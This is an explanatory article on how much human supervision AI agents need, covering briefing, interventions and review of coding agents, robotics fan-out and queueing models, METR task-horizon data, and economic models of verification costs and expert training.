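# How much human work AI agents need, and whether it shrinks as they improve

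## What supervising an agent consists of

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps without a human instruction for each one. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex starts from a written request, then reads the files of a software project, edits them, runs commands and tests the result. Other agents process invoices, answer customers or operate a web browser. Software that only completes the line a programmer is typing is not an agent. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) made the same distinction in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, for which they interviewed 17 developers about overseeing agents.

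Most of these agents are semi-autonomous, meaning they can work alone for stretches but depend on a person at some points. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. A typical session had about four rounds of exchange between the person and the agent, and each prompt led to around ten actions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and about 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

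Supervision labor is all the ongoing human time spent briefing, answering, monitoring, checking, repairing and maintaining agents. It does not include labeling data or training models. An intervention is a single moment when a person must answer, approve, correct or take over. Reading finished work is therefore supervision labor, but it becomes an intervention only if the reader has to send the work back or change it.

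### One bug from start to finish

Suppose that a trading system sometimes places the same order twice, and that a developer gives the bug to a coding agent.

The developer's work began before the bug appeared. Somebody has to write the project's file of standing instructions, which explains how the code fits together and which conventions to follow, and keep it current. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues called this file the most important asset in the arrangement. Somebody also has to decide which files the agent may open, which commands it may run, and whether it can reach live customer data. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 53% restricted what their agents could access.

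The developer then briefs the agent, describing the duplicate orders, what would count as a fix and what the agent must leave alone. This usually takes more than one draft. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers supervise agents on their own tasks, one of which was fixing order bugs in a trading system. Many revised the plan several times, often with the agent's help, before letting the agent start. People leave out what seems obvious to them, and an agent can guess wrong about what is missing. Developers also do not always know in advance how much detail a task needs, or when writing it all down would take more work than fixing the bug themselves.

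An agent may stop partway through a task to ask for permission to run a command, or to ask whether two identical orders a second apart are an error or what the customer intended. Questions interrupt the developer, but an agent that continues on a wrong assumption creates repair work later. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted them to pause before changing critical or security-sensitive code.

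Developers may watch the agent while it runs, but how much they do so is unclear. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2025 rarely watched, perhaps because they had cut their tasks into pieces small enough to judge afterwards. A year later, 57% of the survey's respondents said they watched the output and stepped in when needed. The two groups differ in size and makeup, so this is weak evidence that habits changed. Respondents stepped in more often because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%) than because it was about to run a risky command (34%). So when developers step in, they are often clarifying the task rather than guarding against danger.

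The developer then checks the fix by comparing it with the request, reading the diff (a listing of the lines that changed), running the tests and perhaps placing a few trial orders. This is slow because the developer did not write the code; one interviewee likened it to reading another person's handwriting. Checking everything may also be impossible. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) studied work inside a company that uses agents for nearly everything. It estimates that a person in engineering or research, reading 250 words a minute, would need 424 hours to read a week's output from their agents (cited in Hochstein, 2026, *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*). A week has only 168 hours, so in practice people have to choose what to check.

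If the fix is wrong, the developer can explain the problem to the agent or correct the code by hand. The developer with the trading bugs made one change by hand because "it was faster for me, so I just changed it by myself." When an agent is asked to correct its work, it may also alter other parts of the code. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to review the code again after every round of corrections, so a single bug can require two or three reviews.

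Afterwards the developer may add a line to the standing instructions or write an automatic test to keep the same mistake from recurring. Park and colleagues treat this as an optional stage, and people do skip it. It is a form of meta-work, or work on the agents themselves, such as writing their standing instructions, building monitors and planning their runs. Hochstein notes that at Anthropic, meta-work includes performance reviews of agents and an agent that sorts requests from other agents. Meta-work made up 29% of interactive sessions in the company's infrastructure group, the highest share of any group, though its share of working hours could be quite different.

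An agent that processes invoices needs the same kinds of attention, but from an accountant, who states the rules for matching invoices, approves unusual payments, checks a sample of the results and corrects supplier records. Most of the detailed research concerns software, where tests can at least partly establish whether an output is right. Park and colleagues expect review to depend more on human judgment in fields such as design, which have few such tests.

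### Costs per task, per agent and per organization

These activities grow at different rates. Briefing, answering, checking and repairing recur with every task. Standing instructions, permissions and tool connections are needed for each agent, meaning one configured setup that may handle many tasks. Choosing a supplier, setting rules on customer data and connecting agents to company systems are work for the organization as a whole, and the people who do it may not be the agents' users. One interviewee at a large technology company had to ask another team to integrate the agent and did not know which model that team had picked.

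The distinction matters because human time per task can fall without anyone getting quicker at supervising. In a hypothetical organization, each task takes 20 minutes of human time, each agent needs five hours of upkeep a month, and rules and integration take another 60 hours a month. With a single agent handling 50 tasks a month, each task takes 98 minutes of human time, of which 72 are organizational overhead. With 20 such agents, the figure drops to about 30 minutes. Adding more agents with the same workload can bring it close to 26 minutes, but no lower. Giving each agent more tasks can bring it close to 20, but getting below 20 requires less briefing, checking or repair per task.

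Agents therefore tend to look expensive in a pilot project, because all the fixed work is spread over a few tasks. Once a deployment is mature, that work is spread over many tasks and agents can look cheap, particularly if the accounts leave out the team that did the integration.

### Active minutes and waiting

Elapsed time is a poor guide to human effort. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents in the Anthropic study spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person. At that rate, a five-hour session contains one hour of agent work and four hours of waiting. The developer may have spent those four hours in meetings or on other agents, so they should not be counted as supervision of that session, though the delay can still be harmful.

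People also spend time waiting for agents. The developers whom Park and colleagues observed insisted on separating waiting from monitoring, and the resulting framework has a stage for each. One participant used the gaps to plan the next task. Another said, "I do something else—other work, or I just watch YouTube." Only time spent attending to an agent counts as active. This rule is hard to apply to a developer who writes a report and glances at the agent every few minutes. The glances take only seconds, but the interruptions may considerably damage the report, and no log records that damage.

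### Why the labor goes uncounted

Employers get a bill for an agent's computing, but its supervisor's time is covered by a salary they would pay anyway, so no one has to approve that expense or even notice it.

Software logs also leave out most of it. They record when a person typed a prompt, but not how long they spent reading the answer or trying it out. In November 2025 Anthropic estimated from 100,000 conversations that AI cut the time people needed for their tasks by 80%, but acknowledged that the method could not account for time spent outside the conversation, including time spent validating the work. That missing time could be small for a translated email, but for the trading bug it would include most of the checking.

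The work also comes in small pieces. Approving a command takes a few seconds, and few people would record it as working time. The person supervising has to look at each request to find out whether it matters. An engineer quoted in the Anthropic study compared the agents to children who raise the same alarm over an unopened juice box as over a bleeding finger.

Managers also easily overlook the work of preparing material for an AI, because an employee looking for the right document seems to be doing their ordinary job. *The hidden work of making AI usable*, from Glean, a company that sells workplace AI tools, surveyed 6,000 people who work mainly on computers. Leonardi, a co-author of the research, told the Miami Herald that people spend time correcting output and gathering the files, documents and unwritten knowledge that the AI needs.

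Finally, some of the work moves to colleagues who didn't choose to use the agent. Among the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 21% relied on another developer to review code that an agent had written, and half required extra human review for high-risk changes. Agent-written code also seems to take more effort to review, since only 7% reviewed proposed changes with a lot of AI-generated code in roughly the same way as any others. If a developer saves an hour and a colleague loses 40 minutes, a study that follows only the developer will report a saving of an hour, although the net saving is 20 minutes. Wu and colleagues advise managers to count supervision as work and to leave time for it.

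### Measuring it

Human minutes per accepted result is the most complete measure. An accepted result is an output that passes whatever check the user applies and that the user then uses. The minutes cover all active time, including time spent on discarded outputs and colleagues' reviews, plus a share of upkeep. Multiplying the measure by a wage gives the human part of an agent's cost per accepted result.

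Interventions per agent-hour measures how often an agent needs a person. The rate depends on whether the hours include time the agent spends waiting. An agent that waits 80% of the time has five times as many interventions per hour of work as per hour on the clock. Some sources count actions instead of hours. In 2025 Anthropic reported that the number of actions Claude Code took before it needed human input had risen from about 10 to about 20. If an agent takes twice as many actions between interventions but works three times as fast, its supervisor has to handle 50% more interventions per hour.

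The number of agents per person is the simplest of these measures and the most likely to appear in advertisements. Robotics researchers call it fan-out and estimate it from how long a machine can run unattended and how long a person needs to get it running again.

A hypothetical developer runs eight agents for eight hours each. The agents attempt 40 bug fixes and need 32 interventions. The developer spends three minutes briefing an agent on each fix, three on each intervention and six checking each result, for a total of 456 minutes. The developer accepts 12 of the fixes.

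| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per person | 8 agents ÷ 1 developer | 8 |
| Interventions per agent-hour | 32 interventions ÷ 64 hours | 0.5 |
| Human minutes per accepted result | 456 minutes ÷ 12 fixes | 38 |

If the developer could have fixed such a bug by hand in 30 minutes, working without the agents would have produced 15 fixes that day instead of 12, even though each of the eight agents needed a person only once every two hours. If 24 of the agents' fixes had been good enough to accept, the developer's time per accepted fix would have fallen to 19 minutes, and the other two measures would have stayed the same.

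A careless user can lower the minutes per accepted result simply by accepting more. Half of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed admitted that they sometimes accepted code they only partly understood, because rewriting it would have taken too long. Usage data cannot easily correct for this. When Anthropic analyzed Claude Code sessions, it could look for passing tests or saved changes as signs of success, but it could not see whether anyone later used the code or discarded it.

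## The view that supervision shrinks as agents improve

People who expect supervision to shrink reason that an agent that fails less often needs fewer interventions and less repair, so each unit of its work should take less human time. *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood's 2004 study of people controlling several robots, uses two machines to show how widely the need for attention varies. A car needs steering almost the whole time it is moving, so nobody can drive two at once. A factory robot may take a technician a day to set up, but it then runs for days or months, so one technician can look after many. On this view, AI agents are becoming less like the car and more like the factory robot.

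Robotics researchers made this argument long before there were coding agents. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, reasoned that more autonomous robots may leave their manager with free time, which the manager can use to run more robots. Recent work on AI agents mostly provides evidence for the argument's premise, that agents are becoming more autonomous. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the length of software task leading models can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019, mainly because the models have become more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes. Claude Code also takes a growing number of actions between human inputs, but a more capable agent does not automatically need less attention.

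### Attention demand and fan-out

Neglect time is how long a person can leave a robot or agent alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to set it going again. In 2003 Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, combined the two into a measure of how much of a person's time one robot takes up:

attention demand = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time)

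Fan-out, the number of robots or agents that one person can keep working at once, is the inverse:

fan-out = 1 ÷ attention demand = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose an agent works alone for 30 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention. It takes up 5/35, or one-seventh, of its supervisor's time, so one person can run seven such agents. If it can work alone for 60 minutes, it takes up 5/65, or one-thirteenth, and one person can run 13. One person can also run 13 if the agent still works alone for 30 minutes but needs only two and a half minutes of attention. Making an agent's work quicker to review can therefore increase the number of agents one person can run by as much as improving the agent does.

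The "+ 1" in the formula is the agent the person is attending to. Unlike a car, which keeps moving while someone steers it, a coding agent often stops until it gets an answer. With seven coding agents on the 30-minute schedule, at most six are working at any moment while the seventh gets help.

Olsen and Wood tested the idea by having groups of eight people race for prizes. Each person had 18 simulated robots and had to find ten targets in a maze. The simplest robots drove straight at a goal and stopped at the first obstacle. A second type bounced off obstacles, and a third planned a route around the obstacles it could sense. On average, people kept 1.5 of the simple robots working at once, 2.9 of the bouncing ones and 5.1 of the planning ones. Olsen and Wood calculated that interaction time barely differed between the three types, so people could keep more of the better robots working because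 each one could run longer alone. This is good evidence for the optimistic view, because the robots improved while the task and the controls stayed the same.

In a second race with fewer obstacles, fan-out for the planning robots rose to 9.1. Removing obstacles raised fan-out about as much as replacing bouncing robots with planning ones had. If people give better agents harder work, supervision will shrink less than it would if the work stayed the same.

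Faster robots needed attention more often. When the researchers tripled the speed of the simple robots, the robots reached obstacles sooner and fan-out fell from 2.5 to 0.9, meaning that a person could not keep even one robot moving all the time. But fan-out multiplied by speed, a rough measure of the ground covered, hardly changed, so people covered about as much ground as before with a third as many robots at work. The optimistic view is about human time per unit of work, and fan-out can therefore fall without that time rising.

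### METR's task lengths

The best-known evidence that AI agents can handle longer tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then runs agents on the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can act on its own, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

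In early 2025 the horizon of OpenAI's o3 was around 110 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours late that year. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours, though that estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought that this and other software forecasts were much too conservative. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

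METR's latest update, published on November 20, 2026, uses longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Earlier in November, METR (2026) had judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, where a computer can check success.

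The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Each doubling also doesn't represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

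A supervisor cares more about how the agent does on ordinary work, which is messier than METR's self-contained tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal task length grew between June and October 2026, but much more slowly than the extrapolations implied.

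An agent can learn to do much harder programming and still need its supervisor for many of the same reasons. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's ability. Yet the model sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. Misunderstandings are the most common reason developers give for stepping in.

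### From failure rates to neglect time

The simplest link between capability and neglect time is the constant-hazard model, in which an agent is as likely to fail in its tenth hour of work as in its first. If it fails *h* times per hour on average, the average time between failures is 1/*h* hours, and the chance of working *t* hours without a failure is e^(−*ht*). An agent that fails once every ten hours on average has a 90% chance of completing the first hour without a failure and a 37% chance of completing all ten. Halving the failure rate doubles the average time between failures. If each intervention takes as long as before, the agent then needs half as much attention per hour of work.

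Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a half-life model fitted METR's data well. In this model, each agent's half-life is its 50% time horizon, so it would complete half of the tasks of that length, a quarter of those twice as long and an eighth of those three times as long. In the version that the research organization Forethought published, Ord suggests that the model fits because a task is a series of steps, and failing any of them could end the attempt.

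The half-life is measured in hours of human work, and METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. An agent four times as fast as a person does 12 hours of human work in three hours. If its speed and half-life both double, the supervisor has to return just as often as before but finds twice as much work done each time.

In February 2026 Ord abandoned the constant failure rate. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* relies on a reanalysis that fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, which lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task. The rate is constant if the parameter *k* is 1 and falls if *k* is lower. *k* was below 1 for every AI model and around 0.6 for most. Agents therefore do better than a constant rate would predict on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

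A supervisor usually wants much better odds than 50%. The calculation below is for an agent with a 12-hour horizon that works four times as fast as a person. It assumes that the agent's chance of still being on track after a given amount of work equals its success rate on tasks of that length.

| Required chance that the agent is still on track | Time alone, constant failure rate | Time alone, falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) |
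|---|---|---|
| 50% | 180 minutes | 180 minutes |
| 80% | 58 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 27 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 99% | 2.6 minutes | 9 seconds |

At five minutes per intervention, a supervisor who requires a 90% success rate could oversee about six of these agents if the failure rate is constant, but only two or three if it falls over the course of a task. The bottom row is close to guesswork, because another curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain."

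Every figure in the table doubles if the agent's horizon doubles and *k* stays the same. According to Ord, *k* has changed little as models have improved, while the failure rate has dropped at every stage of a task. The correction therefore lowers the estimated number of agents one person can run, but doesn't change the prediction that the number will grow.

Failures may also depend less on time than either model implies. METR ran a GPT-5 agent on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, and if every run were a coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would end the same way all six times. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes that longer tasks are simply harder, which fits METR's data about as well as the constant-hazard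 model does. If that is right, a supervisor would gain more from knowing which tasks an agent can handle than from checking on it at fixed intervals.

### Agents that need help at the same time

With seven agents, the fan-out formula holds exactly only if each agent asks for help just as the supervisor finishes with the one before. In practice, two or three may stop at once, and the supervisor can help only one at a time.

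The next table shows the effect for agents that work alone for an average of 30 minutes and then need an average of five minutes of attention. Both times now vary randomly, following exponential distributions. The supervisor helps agents in the order they stop, and agents do no work while they wait or get help.

| Agents | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait for help | Agents working at any moment |
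|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 0.7 minutes | 1.7 |
| 4 | 53% | 2.7 minutes | 3.2 |
| 7 | 81% | 7.9 minutes | 4.9 |
| 10 | 96% | 17 minutes | 5.7 |
| 13 | 99% | 30 minutes | 6.0 |

With seven agents, the supervisor is free almost a fifth of the time, but agents wait longer for help than the help takes. Going from seven agents to 13 adds only about one working agent and almost quadruples the average wait. If the agents can work alone for longer, an hour on average, a supervisor with 13 of them keeps about ten working. Queueing reduces the number of agents one person can use, but doubling neglect time still roughly doubles that number.

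*Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) reports the same pattern with real people. Twelve participants directed teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots, which had eight minutes to carry objects out of a maze. As the team grew from two robots to eight, a robot's average wait for the operator's attention rose from 9 seconds to 68. The reported averages imply that the operator was busy 74% of the time with two robots and 93% with eight, and that each robot in the largest team spent half its time waiting. The number of objects collected leveled off at six robots. Teams of six and eight also left more robots in the maze when time ran out, so the paper puts the practical limit at between four and six.

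The simple formula was too pessimistic, predicting between 2.45 and 4.32 robots depending on which team supplied the measurements. Adding waiting time to interaction time made the predictions steadier but even lower. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* also found, through mathematics and simulation, that the largest manageable team is always at least as large as the standard fan-out estimate. How much larger it can be depends partly on how variable the robots are and the order in which the operator serves them.

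The largest team an operator can manage may not be the best one. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo simulated an operator who could use spare time to help robots before their performance fell to the minimum. Robots got the most done when about half of the operator's capacity was free. Two operators with five robots each outperformed one operator with ten, even after the simulation deducted 20% for communication between the operators. The exact figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, especially that extra attention improves a robot's work. That seems plausible for a coding agent that has started on a bad approach, but less so for one doing fine.

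### Misjudging an agent and switching between agents

In the maze study, measured neglect time rose from 22 seconds with two robots to 52 seconds with eight, though the robots were identical. Operators with only two robots had time to return early, which ended the neglect period. Neglect time therefore partly measures the operator's behavior.

Olsen and Wood ran into the same problem. They first measured how long their robots could run without anyone watching, and these figures consistently overstated how long users actually left the robots alone. Users stepped in when they saw dead ends coming, or gave a robot shorter trips than it could manage because they did not trust it to get around small obstacles.

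*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits neglect time into how long a robot can operate by itself and how long its supervisor thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit the more the supervisor misjudges that ability. In the study, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out. The older formula can err in either direction, depending on whether neglect time is measured with a capable robot running undisturbed or with an operator who keeps returning early, so this finding need not contradict the results of Crandall and Cummings.

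A better agent may therefore save its supervisor no time until the supervisor learns to leave it alone for longer. Perkins (2025) ran three experiments for a dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, and found that the number of robots an operator could run depended on how well the operator's attention matched the robots' ability, not on autonomy alone. Commanding robots as a group let the operator run even more of them, but made it harder to see what any one robot was doing and to redirect it.

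Switching between agents also takes time. Olsen and Goodrich divided an interaction into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning its next actions and expressing the plan as a command. They thought understanding the situation was probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were, because the operator has to do it again after every switch. In the maze study, switching took about 1.7 seconds. A developer returning to a half-finished bug fix could easily need several minutes. If regaining context adds three minutes to the five in the earlier example, fan-out drops from 7 to 4.75, and doubling neglect time raises it to 8.5 instead of 13.

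Software can choose which robot the person should help next, but Olsen and Goodrich point out that a bad rule for choosing can be worse than helping the robots in turn. In a windstorm, a security system that shows guards whichever camera detects the most movement will keep showing them trees. Automatic selection may even lengthen the next step, since the person does not know why the system picked that robot.

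These complications help explain why measured fan-outs vary so much. The averages in Olsen and Wood's experiments ran from 0.9 to 9.1, depending on the robots' intelligence and speed and on the maze. Whetten and colleagues report that ratios in practice range from two or three operators for a single robot to one operator for 12 to 16 robots. Search-and-rescue robots are at the low end. *Teams*, part of a survey of human-robot interaction, notes that two or more people typically manage each one, and that uncrewed aircraft usually need both a pilot and someone to run the cameras and other sensors. The survey treats fan-out as a rough guide for designers. It would be a mistake to apply a figure from one kind of work to another.

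### When longer runs need more attention

All the optimistic calculations above hold interaction time fixed while neglect time grows. Olsen and Goodrich warned that the two are not independent. They imagined a robot that accepts instructions in formal logic and can then work alone for a long time. Writing the instructions might take so much effort that the robot would need more human attention overall. They also counted reprogramming by engineers as interaction, and noted that it can take far longer than the robot then runs by itself.

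For a coding agent, the extra effort is likely to come at the end of a run. If the time an agent works alone doubles from 30 to 60 minutes, but the attention it needs also doubles from five minutes to ten, fan-out stays at seven (60 ÷ 10 + 1), and each hour of the agent's work still takes ten minutes of human time. Supervision shrinks only if interaction time grows more slowly than neglect time. This was easy in the robot experiments because a robot stuck at a wall had obviously failed and needed only a new direction. When a coding agent finishes an hour of work and reports success, the supervisor still has to find out whether anything is wrong.

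## The view that checking becomes the bottleneck

The verification cost is the cost of finding out whether an output is right, and most of it pays for the time of someone who knows the subject. This cost hardly matters while agents do small jobs that anyone can judge at a glance. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), argue that it will matter more than anything else once agents do long and consequential work. They expect computing to lower the cost of doing work faster than people can learn to check it, so the amount of checking people can do will limit what agents are worth. The argument is theoretical and doesn't include estimates of these quantities, so the figures that illustrate it below are hypothetical.

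### Two costs and the gap between them

Catalini and colleagues compare two costs for every task. The first is the cost of having an agent do it:

cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

Available knowledge includes a firm's private records as well as everything public. A firm can save money by using an agent once the agent can do a task for less than the wage of a person who could do it. Since computing power and knowledge keep growing, this becomes true of more and more tasks.

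The second is the cost of checking the result:

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback time ÷ expert's experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to find out from the outcome whether the work was right. A programming error may show up within milliseconds, but an investment in a young company can take years to fail. Experience lowers the cost of checking because experts can often foresee the outcome. If an expert earns $100 an hour and can foresee in one hour what would otherwise take ten hours to emerge, checking that task costs $100. At the same ratio, a task whose outcome takes a working year of 2,000 hours to emerge takes 200 hours to check, which costs $20,000.

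That is the cost of 200 hours of work, though the expert may spend only an afternoon reading. Catalini and colleagues justify the charge on the grounds that the expert stays responsible for any mistake until it is discovered. Much of the verification cost in their model is therefore compensation for risk, and it can be high even when supervision takes little work.

People can afford to check a task if checking it costs no more than the most anyone will pay to be sure of the result. The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that agents do more cheaply than people, minus the share that people can afford to check. Suppose agents are cheaper at 70 out of 100 tasks, and people can afford to check 50, including 40 of those 70. The gap is 20 percentage points. The "verifiable share of deployment" is the share of the agents' work that people can afford to check, which here is 40 out of 70, or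 57%. If agents become cheaper at all 100 tasks and people can still afford to check only 50, the gap grows to 50 points and the verifiable share drops to 50%.

The two costs divide the tasks into four zones:

| Zone | Is an agent cheaper than a person? | Can people afford to check? | Example | Tasks out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Fixing the duplicate-order bug, if replaying old orders shows whether the fix works | 40 |
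| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Writing a large program that passes its tests but may hide a security flaw | 30 |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe | 10 |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Choosing which brand-new company to invest in | 20 |

In this example, agents do 30 tasks that nobody can afford to check. The gap is only 20 points because it subtracts the ten tasks in the artisan zone, which people can check but agents do not do. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the danger depends on the size of the runaway risk zone, which the gap measures only roughly.

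### Why firms would skip the check

Catalini and colleagues expect most firms that cannot afford to check an agent's work to use the agent anyway, rather than leave the task to a person. They reason that the firm gets the savings from automation immediately, while the harm from a bad output may come years later and fall on somebody else.

Suppose a person can process a payment dispute for $60 without making mistakes. An agent does it for $5 but gets 2% of disputes wrong. Each mistake causes $5,000 of damage, so the average damage is $100 per dispute. Checking each dispute costs $20 and catches every mistake. The firm bears a tenth of the damage, and customers bear the rest.

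| Method | Cost to the firm | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Person | $60 | $60 |
| Agent, checked | $25 | $25 |
| Agent, unchecked | $15 | $105 |

The firm picks the option that is worst overall. It would start checking if it had to bear more than 20% of the damage. Making checks more expensive would not lead the firm to go back to using a person either. If a check cost $80, the firm would keep using the unchecked agent unless it bore more than 55% of the damage.

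Competition also discourages careful checking. Buyers often cannot tell checked work from unchecked work, so a careful firm has trouble charging more. A firm that develops good ways of checking also pays the whole cost, while its rivals can copy those methods and get much of the benefit.

The damage can grow faster than the number of agents. Catalini and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the amount of unverified work by how far agents have drifted from what people want. If agents do 1,000 hours of work, people verify 600 and the drift is 10%, the equivalent of 40 hours is harmful or wasted. If agents do 2,000 hours and people still verify 600, the figure rises to 140.

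The prediction depends heavily on who bears the consequences of mistakes. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to hire expert checkers where liability is high, as in healthcare, finance and defense. In their model, a firm also spends more on checking as it deploys more agents, because it has more to lose. Half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues admitted accepting some work they had not properly checked. But they were saving their own time, and many of them would have to deal with the resulting code themselves, so shifting harm onto others cannot be the only reason people skip checks.

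### Where future checkers come from

Experts gain experience by doing the work. In the simplest version of the model, experience grows with the time people spend on routine work and deliberate practice, and fades at a constant rate. It eventually settles at a steady level:

experience = (time on routine work + time on practice) ÷ rate of fading

If people spend half their time on routine work, do no separate practice and lose 10% of their experience a year, their experience settles at the equivalent of 5 years of full-time work. If agents take over four-fifths of the routine work, it settles at 1 year. At the same wage, each check then costs five times as much. To make up the lost experience, people would have to spend 40% of their time practicing.

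Catalini and colleagues describe a "missing junior loop," in which firms save money by automating beginners' tasks and years later lack the experts those beginners would have become. Existing experts speed up the process because their corrections become training data for better agents. They cite as evidence a finding by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers. This suggests that firms are already automating beginners' tasks, but it cannot show whether good checkers will be scarce in 2040.

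The model also assumes that people gain experience only from routine work and practice, not from checking agents. Yet a junior developer who reviews 20 fixes a day and finds out which ones fail might learn faster than one who writes two. Catalini and colleagues would reply that beginners learn from running into obstacles and from watching an expert decide what to ignore. They suggest simulated practice as a substitute, but concede that if people can simulate a task perfectly, they can also automate it. Whether reviewing teaches enough probably varies by profession, and the model can't settle it.

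Firms could also pay for training in general skills directly, but rivals can then hire away the people they trained. As Garicano explains in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, employers get around this by having juniors do work that earns the firm money while they learn. A law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses the income that paid for the training.

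Apprenticeships may survive this, because AI can also make a fully trained expert more valuable. Rayo told Kellogg Insight (2026), a business school magazine, that "it's a race between the two." *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) compares the value of a trained person using AI with what the AI produces alone. If the ratio is above *e*, about 2.72, training apprentices is at least as profitable as it was before AI. If an AI alone produces $40,000 of work a year, a trained person using it would have to produce about $109,000. Below that ratio, training gets shorter and apprenticeships may collapse. A later version of the paper replaces the AI working alone with a novice who knows just enough to outperform it. Under either version, the junior loop breaks in only some professions.

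Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models beginners who learn by working beside experts. In his model, automating entry-level work raises output at first, but can slow later growth when it moves beginners away from the best experts, even if just as many beginners have jobs. Technology that lets more beginners learn from the best experts has the opposite effect. Counting junior jobs may therefore not reveal which effect is occurring.

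### Experts who see only the exceptions

Economists modeled scarce expert time long before AI agents existed. In the knowledge hierarchies that Garicano introduced in 2000, workers handle routine problems and pass the ones they can't solve to experts. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) explains that experts can apply the same knowledge repeatedly but have limited hours, so a team saves those hours for hard problems.

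The number of workers one expert can support follows from how often they need help and how long it takes. Suppose each worker takes on one problem an hour and can solve a share *z* of them. The worker then asks for help with a share 1 − *z*. Each request takes *h* hours of the expert's time, whether or not the expert knows the answer. In an hour, *n* workers use up *n* × (1 − *z*) × *h* hours of that time. The expert is fully busy when this equals one hour, so:

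*n* = 1 ÷ (*h* × (1 − *z*))

This number, the expert's span, is almost the same as fan-out. The average of 1 ÷ (1 − *z*) hours between a worker's requests corresponds to neglect time, and *h* corresponds to interaction time. The formula for span lacks the "+ 1" in the fan-out formula because this model ignores the time a worker loses while getting help.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI agents that can work alone or help others. In its numerical examples, answering a request for help takes an expert half as long as working on a whole problem. An expert can support about 3.5 agents if the agents solve 42.5% of problems, and about 13 if they solve 85%. Doubling the success rate almost quadruples the number of agents an expert can support because the failure rate falls from 57.5% to 15%.

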